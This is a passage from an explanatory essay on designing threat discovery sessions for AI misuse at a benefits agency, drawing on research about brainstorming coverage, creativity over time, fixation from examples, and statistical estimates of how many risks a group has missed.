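Suppose twelve generalists each have a 1% chance of thinking of the emergency-advance route. The probability that they all miss it is 0.99¹², or 0.89, so the session finds it 11% of the time. If a claims assessor with a 50% chance replaces one generalist, the probability that everyone misses it falls to 0.99¹¹ × 0.5, or 0.45, and the session finds it 55% of the time. A session of only generalists would need about 80 of them to do as well.

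The percentages are invented, and the result depends on how specialised the route is. If each generalist had a 5% chance of finding the route instead of 1%, a group of twelve would find it 46% of the time. Replacing one of them with the assessor would raise this to 72%, and a group of about 25 generalists could match that.

By the same formula, losing some people's ideas lowers the chance of finding the route more than losing others'. Suppose that waiting to speak halves a person's chance of contributing the route. If this happens to all eleven generalists, the chance of finding the route drops from 55% to 53%. If it happens only to the assessor, the chance drops to 33%. A procedure that keeps the assessor from waiting can therefore raise the chance of finding this route more than one that makes everyone else more productive.

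Expected coverage is the average of P(found) over all routes. Suppose the agency is exposed to 80 routes. Fifty are common, and each participant has a 20% chance of listing each one. Thirty are expert-dependent, and a generalist has a 1% chance of listing each one. Six specialists each know a different five of these thirty and have a 50% chance of listing each of those five. On all other routes, they do as well as a generalist.

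| Participants | Common routes found, out of 50 | Expert-dependent routes found, out of 30 | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 generalists | 46.6 | 3.4 | 62% |
| 24 generalists | 49.8 | 6.4 | 70% |
| 6 generalists and 6 specialists | 46.6 | 16.6 | 79% |

Doubling the number of generalists nearly doubles the number of rare routes found, from 3.4 to 6.4, but that still leaves most of the thirty undiscovered. Replacing half of the generalists with specialists finds far more of them without enlarging the meeting. If nobody in the room could think of a route, every p is zero, and more ideas from the same people will not find it.

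### What shared background does to the calculation

The formula assumes that people succeed or fail independently of one another. This assumption fails for colleagues with the same training, because they tend to know and overlook the same things.

The benefits session has two claims assessors. If each has an independent 50% chance of listing the emergency-advance route, the session finds it 77% of the time. But suppose that only people from the agency's emergency desk know about the advances, and that the agency picks both assessors from one office, which has an even chance of being the emergency desk. Then either both assessors list the route or neither does. Each still has a 50% chance, but the session finds the route only 55% of the time, so the second assessor adds nothing. Organisers who invite two assessors would do better to take them from different offices.

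The assumption also fails when participants hear one another, which can help or hinder them. A remark by the former helpline manager might remind an assessor of a weakness, or it might keep everyone thinking about telephones. Later sections examine both effects.

### How little usability evaluators overlap

Usability evaluators inspect a program's screens or watch people use it, then list the places where users will struggle. Their work resembles threat discovery more closely than the tourist question does, because each program has a limited but unknown number of real problems, and any that evaluators miss stay in the product.

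In 1993 Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer described this search with a simplified version of the coverage formula. If a program has N problems and each evaluator finds any given problem with probability λ, then n evaluators together should find N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ) of them. The total rises steeply with the first few evaluators and then flattens. With λ at 30%, one evaluator finds 30% of the problems and five find 83%, which makes small teams look sufficient.

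A single average probability, however, can conceal problems that evaluators rarely find. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a 58% chance that any one evaluator finds each, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. The average is still 30%, but five evaluators will find 99% of the easy problems and only 10% of the hard ones. That is 54% overall, instead of the 83% that the formula predicts from the average. The organisers of a threat discovery session could make the same mistake if they measured how often participants list well-known routes, put that rate into the formula and concluded that they had found nearly everything.

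Even people who look at the same evidence report different problems. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed videotapes of the same four test sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. Leaving out one evaluator at random would have removed about eleven problems from the list on average. Overlap was greater for severe problems, of which 41% were found by all four and 22% by only one.

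Experience does not remove the differences between evaluators. *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, found them among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) later had 19 experienced professionals analyse recordings of five users. Nine of them watched moderated sessions, and on average each reported 33% of the problems that the nine reported between them. Since all nine may have missed some problems, 33% is an upper limit on their average coverage.

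Sauro, Atkins and colleagues point out in *Is What You See What You Get?* that evaluators are more likely to find different problems when they use different methods, tasks or users. The amount of overlap also depends on who decides whether two descriptions refer to the same problem, because people often disagree about this. Someone who merges two similar forgery routes will report more overlap than someone who keeps them apart.

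Little overlap means that each extra participant in a threat discovery session is likely to add something new, but also that the pooled list is probably still far from complete. Usability evaluators could also see the evidence on tape, whereas the specialists have to supply much of theirs from memory. A later section covers how much threat-modelling teams' findings overlap.

### How often large pools of ideas repeat themselves

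Twelve people may be too few to show much repetition. *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2011) studied larger pools. Between 47 and 63 students answered each of five questions about new products or businesses, usually with five ideas each and without seeing anyone else's, for a total of 1,368 ideas. Other students then read overlapping lists of about 80 ideas and marked identical or nearly identical ones.

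Kornish and Ulrich treated two ideas as the same if at least 70% of the people who saw both said they were. They then used the amount of repetition to estimate how many different ideas an unlimited number of similar students would produce. Dividing the number of different ideas found by that estimate gives a rough figure for coverage.

| Question | Ideas collected | Different ideas | Estimated total | Share of total found |
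|---|---|---|---|---|
| New businesses | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 10% |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 9% |
| Products for students, 2008 | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 13% |
| Products for students, 2009 | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 13% |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 25% |

Between 87% and 96% of the ideas were different from one another, yet by these estimates the students had found only 9% to 25% of the ideas people like them could think of. The estimated totals are uncertain. For new businesses, the 95% interval runs from about 1,200 to 3,700 ideas. The totals also depend on when two ideas count as the same. When agreement from half of the raters was enough, the share of different ideas fell to between 69% and 87%.

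The pools covered a much larger share of the kinds of ideas than of the individual ideas. When Kornish and Ulrich grouped similar ideas into broad categories, such as travel or carrying small items, they estimated that each pool had reached 84 to 90% of the categories. If the same is true of threats, a moderately large session could find most of the broad kinds of fraud while missing most of the specific routes. Participants could then work through each kind separately. The narrowest question, about classroom technologies, produced the most repetition and the highest coverage, which is another reason to give each specialist one part of the agency's process.

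Kornish and Ulrich also asked whether unusual ideas were more valuable. In five of ten tests, ideas that resembled many others received significantly higher ratings from fellow students, and unusual ideas did not receive significantly higher ratings in any test. Frequent suggestions may reflect a need that many people share. Similarly, a threat route that many participants think of may also occur to many fraudsters, so the agency shouldn't dismiss obvious entries. But it needs little special effort to collect them, because almost any session will list them.

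The estimated totals include only ideas that people similar to the participants would produce. Kornish and Ulrich illustrate this with surgical instruments, for which schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would each produce a different set of ideas. Likewise, if a thousand generalists listed fraud routes until they were only repeating one another, the estimated number remaining would be close to zero, even if none of them had heard of emergency advances.

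## How ideas change over a session and when to stop

Reinig and Briggs found that the share of groups' ideas that were good remedies fell over a 40-minute session. However, psychologists have reported since the 1950s that a person's later ideas come more slowly but tend to be more original, a pattern they call the serial order effect.

Christensen, Guilford and Wilson first showed in 1957 that answers become more creative as time passes. They gave adults 12 to 16 minutes on tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an object, and had them draw a line under their latest answer every two minutes. Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, point out that the published curves left out people with fewer than 6, 8 or 10 answers, depending on the task, so the curves describe only the more productive participants.

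The two results are compatible because they concern different qualities. The experts in Reinig and Briggs's experiment gave top marks to remedies that were easy to carry out and would work, however ordinary they were. In a single study, *Generating More Ideas Makes Me Feel Better*, Puente-Díaz and Cavazos-Arroyo (2025) found that later ideas were rated more original but less effective. Late entries in a threat discovery session may likewise be rarer and less likely to work, so a run of bad entries is weak evidence that no routes are left.

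### Why later ideas are more original

The older explanation builds on a theory that Mednick published in 1962. Thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall, and this effect spreads outwards through memory. A person asked for uses for a brick thinks of walls first and needs time to reach less obvious uses.

Beaty and Silvia proposed that people also change their strategy. They drew on work by Gilhooly and colleagues (2007), who asked people to think aloud while listing uses for objects. About 97% began by recalling uses they already knew, which produced the least creative answers. Many never stopped doing this, but most eventually switched to a more productive strategy, such as mentally taking the object apart and finding uses for the pieces.

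To compare the two explanations, Beaty and Silvia gave 133 students ten minutes to type unusual uses for a brick. Software recorded the time of each answer, and three raters who did not know the order scored the answers for creativity. The students also took six tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. If ideas improve only because activation spreads, intelligence should not affect how much they improve. If people have to drop a poor strategy and find a better one, more intelligent students should do this sooner, so they should start well and improve less.

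In Beaty and Silvia's study, students' ideas became more creative over ten minutes, levelling off towards the end. The rise was smaller among students with higher intelligence scores, and the highest scorers' first ideas were about as creative as their last. Those students took no longer than the others to type a first idea, so they were probably not waiting silently for the obvious ones to pass. Beaty and Silvia call this evidence indirect because they did not observe the students' strategies, and they accept that spreading activation plays some part. *Neural correlates of serial order effect in verbal divergent thinking* (2017), a brain-recording study, also attributes the rise in creativity partly to people suppressing obvious ideas and switching categories.

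The difference matters to organisers because people can change strategy early in a session. Without prompting, the payments analyst at the benefits agency will probably start with frauds she has already seen. An organiser could ask her at the outset to consider what a fraudster could fake at each step of the payment run. The next section covers prompts of this kind.

### How much later ideas gain

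People's later ideas are reliably more creative than their earlier ones, but only slightly. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *“Robust” but Tiny*, analysed 4,752 uses that 202 people in Germany had listed for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope, with two and a half minutes for each object. Later answers were more creative on all three of their measures, but an answer's position in the sequence explained at most 3.5% of the variation in creativity. They calculate that position explained about 5% in Beaty and Silvia's experiment and less than 2% in several others. People whose ideas improved strongly for one object did not reliably show the same improvement for another, so organisers could not tell in advance which participants will do best late in a session.

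People also produce fewer ideas as a session goes on. Beaty and Silvia's students averaged 13.6 uses for a brick in ten minutes, most of them in the first few minutes. Suppose a specialist writes 20 entries in the first half-hour, 10% of them rare, and 8 in the second, 20% of them rare. The second half-hour yields 1.6 rare entries against 2 in the first, so it is nearly as productive for finding rare routes, though the slower pace would make it feel much worse.

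Shaw and Ramirez found the effect in a task with stricter demands than listing uses for a brick. They gave 155 students eight minutes to find different strategies for solving a mathematics problem. New strategies became harder to find, but raters judged the later ones more creative.

Someone who keeps producing ideas may also have less time to develop each one. Gonthier and Besançon (2024), in *It is not always better to have more ideas*, gave 595 people four idea-generation tasks and scored each idea for how original and how elaborate it was. Later ideas were again more original. But people who listed fewer ideas gave more original and more elaborate ones at every point in the sequence.

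This comparison is between different people, so it does not show that asking someone to write less would improve their ideas. It also concerns the average idea, and a long list of weaker ideas can still cover more. The warning about elaboration still applies to harm routes, because a route with a missing step is hard to check. Reviewers can do little with "Abuse the emergency advance" until the claims assessor explains which check the fraudster avoids and how. Organisers could ask for short entries first, while ideas are coming quickly, and then give each writer time to fill in the steps.

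### What people expect from carrying on

People tend to underestimate how many more ideas they will produce if they continue. Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, asked 24 students to list original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. After ten minutes the students had about 22 ideas each and predicted they would produce 9.8 more in another ten minutes. They produced 15.0, and raters found the later ideas slightly more original. Predictions were accurate for arithmetic problems, which suggests that the error comes from how creative work goes: attempts often fail, and people cannot tell how close they are to the next idea.

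The error can cost people money. In another of the experiments, people earned two cents for every way they found to raise donations for a charity. After four minutes, they could pay a small fee to continue for four more. Those who declined earned 17 cents on average, while a control group that had to continue earned 30. People decided whether to stop based more on how difficult the work had felt than on how many ideas they had produced.

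Across eight studies in *The creative cliff illusion* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2020), people expected their creativity to fall during a session, but on aggregate it stayed the same or improved. In one study, students and alumni of a comedy school had up to 15 minutes to write captions for a cartoon contest. According to Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021), those who believed that the best ideas come early submitted fewer captions, and the judges rated fewer of theirs as highly creative.

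That article concludes that people's best ideas are "still to come", which goes further than the evidence. Given how small the serial order effect is in Barbot and colleagues' data, the safer conclusion is that quality does not collapse when ideas slow down. Organisers could still tell the specialists about the illusion before they start, since telling people about it weakened it in one of the eight studies.

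### Stopping rules and breaks

Most experiments end when the time is up, so they show little about how people decide to stop. In *Persistence in brainstorming*, Nijstad, van Vianen and colleagues set no time limit for interactive and nominal groups of three students. They told half of the participants to continue until they ran out of ideas and the other half until they were satisfied with their performance. Interactive groups continued longer than nominal groups, but this does not make them more thorough, since members of a talking group spend much of the extra time listening.

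Both rules rely on feelings that can mislead. A person who seems to have run out of ideas may only have exhausted one line of thought, such as forged documents. Satisfaction can mislead too. Group members usually overrate their output, partly because they notice fewer of their own failed attempts. *The illusion of group productivity* (2005) reports three studies that support this explanation. Satisfaction changed when the researchers changed how often people failed. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists another possible explanation, that group members later mistake other people's ideas for their own.

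A break is a reasonable response when ideas slow down. Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined many experiments in which people set a problem aside and came back to it. Breaks helped on average, and helped more with open-ended idea generation than with puzzles that have one solution. The benefit was smaller when people did demanding work during the break, so the specialists shouldn't spend theirs answering email. A break also lets organisers count the ideas produced so far.

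### Why an incomplete list feels complete

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this problem with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to divide a failure into its possible causes. Their tree of reasons a car might fail to start had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw the whole tree attributed 7.8% of failures to that last branch.

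Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to these three, so the second group should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems". They attributed only 14% to it, which means they failed to account for most of the missing causes. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

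The same thing happens when people make the list themselves. Gettys and colleagues (1987) asked people to list possible actions in response to practical problems. People listed few of the important ones, yet believed their lists were nearly complete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) had people write down their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then showed them a longer list and asked which of its objectives were relevant. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked as relevant, and they rated the ones they had missed almost as important as the ones they had written down.

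People judge a list by what they can recall, so the ideas they failed to think of do not lower their opinion of it. Bond and colleagues' participants could recognise what they had missed because somebody else had prepared a fuller list. Nobody has such a list for unfamiliar uses of AI, so the twelve specialists could finish their session satisfied and never learn that they had missed half the routes.

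### Estimating what is missing from repeated mentions

Organisers can estimate how many routes are missing by counting how many participants independently named each route on the pooled list. If nearly every route came from several people, similar participants could probably add few more. If most came from only one person each, many probably remain.

Suppose the twelve specialists write separately. Together they make 100 mentions of 60 different routes. Forty routes have one mention, ten have two, and the remaining ten share the other 40 mentions. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next mention will be a new route:

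chance of a new route ≈ routes named once ÷ all mentions = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%

This is because any of the 100 mentions could have come last, and it would then have been new only if no other mention named the same route. That is true of 40 of them, so the 101st mention has roughly a 40% chance of naming a new route.

The Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984 and ecologists use to count species, gives a minimum for the total number of routes. If f₁ is the number of routes named once and f₂ the number named twice, then:

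total ≥ routes found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 60 + 1,600 ÷ 20 = 140

The extra term estimates the number of routes that nobody named. Suppose there are N routes, all equally easy to think of, with an average of m mentions each. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent chance events, about Ne⁻ᵐ routes receive no mention, Nme⁻ᵐ receive one and Nm²e⁻ᵐ/2 receive two. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. When some routes are harder to think of than others, more go unnamed, so 140 is a minimum. When each person names a route at most once, a version of the estimate multiplies the added 80 by 11/12 for twelve participants, giving a total of 133.

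By the Chao1 estimate, the group has listed at most 43% of the routes (60 of 140), though many specialists may already feel finished.

The organisers can decide before the session to stop when the estimated chance that the next mention is new falls to a threshold, such as 10%. After each round of separate writing, they recalculate this chance for each part of the agency's process. Suppose 60 of the 100 mentions concern document checks, and 12 of those are routes named only once, which gives 20%. Another 15 mentions concern the payment run, and 13 of those are routes named only once, which gives 87%. The next round should concentrate on the payment run.

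This also helps with a question Reinig and Briggs's experiment left open, whether good ideas become scarcer because few remain or because people are stuck. If the specialists are stuck on forged documents, the estimate for document checks will be low, while other parts of the process will have high estimates or hardly any mentions. A part with no mentions has no estimate, and the organisers should send people there first.

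Cost seldom justifies stopping much earlier. Suppose an hour of the twelve specialists' time costs €1,200 and yields 24 mentions, or €50 each. At the 10% threshold, a new route costs €500 to obtain and, on the figures used earlier, €300 to check. If leaving a real route open would cost the agency €2 million, continuing is worthwhile as long as more than one in 2,500 of the new entries is real and would otherwise go unlisted. The specialists' tiredness or other commitments will likely end the session before continuing stops being worthwhile. The organisers can then give the team ranking the entries the estimate of how much is probably missing, along with the list.

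### What makes the estimates wrong

Both estimates depend on participants naming routes independently. If the specialists type into a shared list, they will avoid repeating what is already there. Nearly every route will appear only once, and the estimates will imply an almost endless supply of routes. If they talk first, several may write down a route that one of them mentioned, and the list will look more complete than it is. The organisers should count only what people wrote separately, before any discussion.

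Giving each specialist a separate part of the process should reduce free riding, but it also removes repeats. If only one person considers the payment run, every route there will be mentioned only once. The count is meaningful only if at least two people, and preferably more, cover each part.

The estimates can change a lot when people disagree about whether two entries describe the same route. Suppose a second organiser decides that 20 of the 40 routes named once are ten pairs of duplicates. The list now has 50 routes, with 20 named once and 20 named twice. The chance that the next mention is new falls from 40% to 20%, and the Chao1 total falls from 140 to 60. Two people should sort the entries separately, and if their totals differ this much, the organisers should report both.

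Mistaken entries push the estimates up, because an error that only one person makes looks like a rare route. The reviewers can recalculate after rejecting the routes that cannot work. Stopping early probably pushes the estimates down. People tend to write the common routes first, so the next entry from someone who keeps going is more likely to be new than the Good-Turing estimate suggests.

Like Kornish and Ulrich's totals, these estimates cover only the routes that people similar to the participants would name. One check is to ask someone from a different background to write a short list of routes without seeing the main one. If six of that person's ten routes are already on the main list, the session has found roughly 60% of the routes such a person would think of, though ten routes are too few for a precise estimate.

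### Specialists working for several hours

The experiments on the serial order effect lasted between 2.5 and 16 minutes, so they cannot show what happens in a third hour. Tired specialists may stop improving or get worse. The mistaken belief that creativity falls seems to persist over longer periods, since Lucas and Nordgren also found it in a study that ran over several days.

Expertise only partly protects people from underestimating how many more ideas they can produce. Lucas and Nordgren asked 45 comedy performers, most of them professionals or aspiring professionals, to write endings for a scene. The performers predicted they would write 5.3 more endings in another four minutes and wrote 6.1, a smaller error than the students made, though on a different task. Years of training did not affect the size of the error. Kellogg Insight reports that people who often do creative work expected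 their creativity to stay level, which is closer to the truth. Specialists who assess claims or test software may have less practice at creative work.

The serial order effect is likely to matter least for routes that depend on expert knowledge, because a specialist's most obvious idea can be the rarest on a mixed group's list. A claims assessor might write down the emergency advance in the first minute because she deals with it every day. Organisers therefore gain more from 15 minutes with an assessor than from another hour with eleven generalists.

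## How examples and other people's ideas help or narrow the search

While specialists write, organisers can give them a published list of AI risks, show them a sample harm route, project a shared list on the wall, or start everyone with a blank page. Seeing an idea can remind people of related knowledge they would not otherwise have thought of. It can also lead them to write variations on that idea and overlook others. Psychologists call this fixation, and either an example or a familiar solution can cause it.

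In Nijstad and Stroebe's memory model, the same process can help or narrow the search. Reading about a cloned voice makes it easier for the payments analyst to recall what she knows about telephone fraud. This helps if she would never have thought about telephones, but not if it takes up time she would otherwise have spent on the payment run, which she knows better than anyone else in the room.

### Engineers who copied the faults in an example

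In 1991 Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of the students saw a sample design first. As Smith reports in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, both groups produced the same number of designs, but students who had seen the sample were far more likely to reproduce its features, including the bad ones. For example, the sample measuring cup lacked a necessary device to prevent overflow, and students who saw it tended to leave out the device too.

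In one experiment, some students saw a sample coffee cup with a mouthpiece and a leaky straw. The instructions pointed out these faults and told students not to use either feature, but students who had seen the sample used them anyway. In another experiment, designs by students who had seen a sample scored lower on measures of creativity. According to *Idea fixation in design*, most of the experiments used senior mechanical engineering students, and one used professional engineers, who also fixated.

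People could copy features of sample harm routes in the same way. If every sample route on a handout involves somebody submitting a false claim, the specialists might list dozens of false claims and never consider diverting payments from genuine claimants.

In 1993, Smith, Ward and Schumacher found the same effect when they asked people to invent toys or draw creatures from another planet. Half of the participants first saw three examples. The example creatures looked different from each other, but all had four legs, two antennae and a tail. People who saw them drew as many creatures as everyone else, but their creatures had these features far more often, even when the researchers asked for ideas as different from the examples as possible.

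### Why warnings don't help much

People who have just succeeded with one method can miss a simpler one. In an older demonstration, Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. With jars of 8, 35 and 3 units and a target of 21, the solution is B − A − 2C. The same formula solves the next eight puzzles, and most people keep using it. In the tenth puzzle, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The formula gives 42, and people get stuck even though A − C gives the answer.

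Smith argues that people recall a recent idea involuntarily, so a warning cannot keep it out of mind. He also describes how people who memorise a list of words and then see some of them at the start of the test recall fewer of the others. Each word they see becomes easier to recall again and crowds out the rest. A claims assessor who knows ten weaknesses in the agency's process and reads four of them on a handout might find the other six harder to recall. But her knowledge comes from years of work and should be more robust than a list of words learned in a laboratory.

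*Exposure effects in design idea generation* considers whether examples simply use up some of the answers people would otherwise have given, leaving fewer kinds to find, without any unconscious copying. This possibility matters when organisers judge a handout, because a participant who omits a route already listed there has lost nothing.

### How groups converge on the same few categories

Members of a group give one another examples. Larey and Paulus reported in 1999 that interactive groups covered fewer categories of ideas than nominal groups did. The interactive groups talked, so waiting to speak could have contributed to the narrowing.

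Kohn and Smith had students type their ideas, so no one had to wait for a turn to speak. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes their three experiments, in which students had 20 minutes to list ways to improve Texas A&M University. In the first, groups of four who could read one another's ideas in a chat window produced fewer ideas, in fewer categories, than nominal groups.

In the second experiment, each student had one partner, secretly working for the researchers, who sent between one and twenty typical ideas from common categories such as food or transport. Students who saw many of these ideas covered fewer categories, and their ideas were less novel. They rarely reached unusual categories that their partner had not mentioned. The number of ideas did not change significantly, so they had more ideas per category on average. Someone judging the session by the length of the list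 would not have noticed any harm.

In the third experiment, some of the students who had seen typical ideas during the first half spent five minutes on an unrelated task before continuing. In the second half, they produced 86% more ideas, in 57% more categories, than students who continued without a break. The break had no effect on students who had not seen the typical ideas. *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, Kohn's dissertation, describes the findings on breaks as mixed. Still, the specialists have more reason to take a break after reading a shared list than after writing alone.

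Narrowing reduces coverage most when everyone narrows in the same direction. If the document examiner thinks only about forgery and the payments analyst only about bank details, their pooled list still covers both topics. But if both have just read the same ten entries about forgery, their list may leave out bank details.

### When other people's ideas help

*Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reports evidence that exchanging ideas can stimulate people, so groups might gain from it once nobody has to wait to speak. In *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming*, Leggett Dugosh and Paulus (2005) showed 160 people either many or few ideas, either common or unique. People produced more ideas of their own after seeing many ideas rather than few, and after seeing common ideas rather than unique ones. Seeing many ideas helped more when the instructions encouraged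 people to compare themselves with others, so part of the gain probably came from competition. People who remembered more of the ideas they had seen also produced more.

In *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, Nijstad (2002) showed people ideas that were either similar to one another or drawn from many categories. Seeing varied ideas led people to cover more categories, while seeing similar ideas led them to produce more ideas within a few.

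Exposure to rare ideas does not reliably help people produce more ideas. *On the effectiveness of group brainstorming* (1993) exposed people working alone to a stream of rare ideas, common ideas or none, and found no support for the expected benefit of rare ones. Rare ideas can still be useful to combine. The Psychologist describes a study by Kohn, Paulus and Choi in which groups combined rare ideas into more novel and more feasible proposals than people working alone did. Girotra and colleagues found no benefit from building on others' ideas in a product task, but combining rare ideas is closer than that task to building a harm route with several steps.

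*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a meta-analysis of 43 design studies, provides the broadest evidence on examples. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, as the fixation experiments would predict, but their ideas were more novel on average. Ideas that copied more from the examples tended to be of higher quality. The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw few examples and when those examples were uncommon. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single uncommon example may lead someone to search deeply in one remote area instead of moving between familiar ones.

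This conflicts with Leggett Dugosh and Paulus, who found that many common ideas worked best. However, they counted ideas, while the gains in the meta-analysis were in novelty and quality. A common idea is probably easier to continue from, and an uncommon one starts people further from the usual answers. That does not explain why typical ideas in Kohn and Smith's experiment did not increase the number of ideas. The review *Inspiration and fixation* covers 25 studies with a similar approach and finds that their methods and results vary widely. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, propose that some examples restrict people to the usual kind of solution while others take them outside it. For fraud, a phishing email would be an example of the first kind, and a fake landlord who exists only as a chatbot might be an example of the second.

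When the goal is coverage, higher average novelty matters little if whole categories disappear. The organisers could get some of the benefit with much less narrowing by giving each specialist a different uncommon example. Each person might then search one remote area, and the pooled list would cover all twelve areas.

### Category prompts and divided problems

A prompt can direct people to an area without giving them an idea to copy. For example, an organiser can list the steps of the payment run and ask the specialists what a fraudster could fake at each one.

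In 1996, Dennis, Valacich and two co-authors gave some groups working by computer all three parts of a question at once, and gave others one part at a time, each with its own time limit. The groups that worked through the parts in turn produced 60% more ideas. The researchers credited both the time limits, which sped people up, and the division, which spread attention more evenly over the problem. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe reported in 2007 that having people think about one part of a topic beforehand led to more ideas, and more original ones, about that part.

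Prompts also narrow the search, because the person who writes them has already decided where people will look. In an invented example, the agency is exposed to 80 routes, of which 60 fall within the parts of the process that the prompts name and 20 fall outside them. Using prompts raises the share of routes the session finds inside those parts from 50% to 70%, but lowers the share it finds outside them from 50% to 20%.

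| | Routes found inside the prompted parts, out of 60 | Routes found outside them, out of 20 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 30 | 10 | 50% |
| Prompts | 42 | 4 | 58% |

Coverage rises, but the session now misses 16 of the 20 routes the organisers had not thought to ask about, up from 10. Nobody could tell this from the resulting list. People barely noticed the missing branches in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's fault trees, and specialists working through a tidy set of prompts are unlikely to do better.

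Prompts are therefore most useful after people have spent some time writing without them. The organisers can build them from the agency's actual process, add the kinds of fraud that came up in the first round, and finish with a blank "anything else" category. This category needs its own time limit, because otherwise people will probably treat it as a sign that the work is over. Ready-made sets such as the Security Cards, which a later section covers, save time but can also narrow the search if everybody uses the same set.

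### Whether to hand out a list of AI risks first

A developer that runs a threat discovery session will usually already have a list of threats, perhaps a published taxonomy or the four risks in the European Commission's Code. Handing out the list at the start keeps participants from spending the first half-hour writing down threats that other people published years ago.

Comparing the two orders fairly is harder than it looks. Suppose a published list has 30 routes that apply to the agency, and the session goes as follows.

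| | Specialists write first | Specialists read the list first |
|---|---|---|
| Routes the specialists write | 60 | 45 |
| Of these, routes already on the published list | 20 | 0 |
| New routes | 40 | 45 |
| Routes on both lists together | 70 | 75 |

Reading first made the combined list five routes longer, although the specialists themselves wrote 15 fewer. These figures do not show how many kinds of fraud the new routes cover, which is the measure on which Kohn and Smith found harm. If the 45 new routes found after reading are mostly variations on the published ones, while the 40 found without reading include two kinds of fraud that nobody had considered, the 40 are more useful. Another team can add variations to a kind of fraud only once somebody has named it.

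The experiments favour having participants write down their own ideas before they read a list of examples, since telling them to think beyond the list probably won't undo the effect of reading it. The most valuable participants may also lose the most by reading first. A general list of AI risks will not mention emergency advances, so reading it can only draw the claims assessors towards subjects that any other participant could cover.

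The organisers still have good reasons to hand out the list later. Like Bond and colleagues' participants, specialists may recognise things on a fuller list that they had failed to write down. The published list can also serve as a rough test of the session's coverage, provided the specialists don't all read it at the start. In the invented case, they had independently written down 20 of its 30 routes. Published lists favour well-known routes, so the session's real coverage is probably below two-thirds.

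Participants can write alone, take a short break on something unrelated, read the list and then write alone again. Smith similarly suggests that people alternate between working alone and working as a group when brainstorming in general. The drawback is that the specialists spend time on the 20 duplicates, but this is a small part of a three-hour session. If the organisers need to show what a harm route looks like, they can take the sample from an unrelated field, such as insurance, so that participants copy its level of detail and not its content.

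### Suggestions from language models

Many participants will want to use a language model, which can supply examples on any subject at any time. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI help scores higher on creativity than about 61% of people without it, and a typical diversity score with AI help is lower than about 81% of those without.

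The diversity studies cover business concepts, research proposals and short stories. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, 293 people wrote short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with GPT-4's ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

Coverage depends on the group's combined list. If each of the twelve specialists takes five suggestions from a model and none overlap, the list gains 60 entries, but if they all take the same five, it gains only five. Web searches may cause a similar problem. *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which searching helped individuals think of more uses for everyday objects but could reduce the group's creativity.

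Seeing a model's ideas does not always make people's ideas more alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people a mix of ideas from earlier participants and ChatGPT, then asked them to suggest uses for everyday objects. When the mix included many AI ideas, the participants' collective ideas became more diverse, though individual ideas were no more creative. The result may differ because participants saw a prepared selection instead of holding their own conversations with a model. Holzner and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025, so their results come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models might give more varied suggestions.

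Most of these comparisons mix the person's ideas with the model's. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) separated them. Seventy-five people brainstormed in an app, and some could request ideas from a model whenever they liked. A person and a model together did better than a person alone on the number, variety, novelty and value of ideas. But people with access to the model had no better ideas of their own than people working alone, and may have had fewer. The researchers suggest that people sensibly saved effort because the model was doing well, which they call "smart loafing".

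Comparing a person who uses a model with a person working alone is like comparing four people with one. A fairer test would compare the person using the model with the pooled lists of a person and a model working separately. The model did not improve the participants' own ideas, so the simplest explanation is that the gain came from adding its ideas to theirs. An organiser can get that gain by generating the model's list separately and adding it after the first round of writing, without showing the specialists anything.

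### Whether fixation should occur in threat discovery sessions

Jansson and Smith found fixation in professional engineers, so it is better supported outside the student population than most findings in this field. Experience evidently did not stop the engineers from copying a sample, and nothing suggests that higher stakes would, because people do not notice they are copying.

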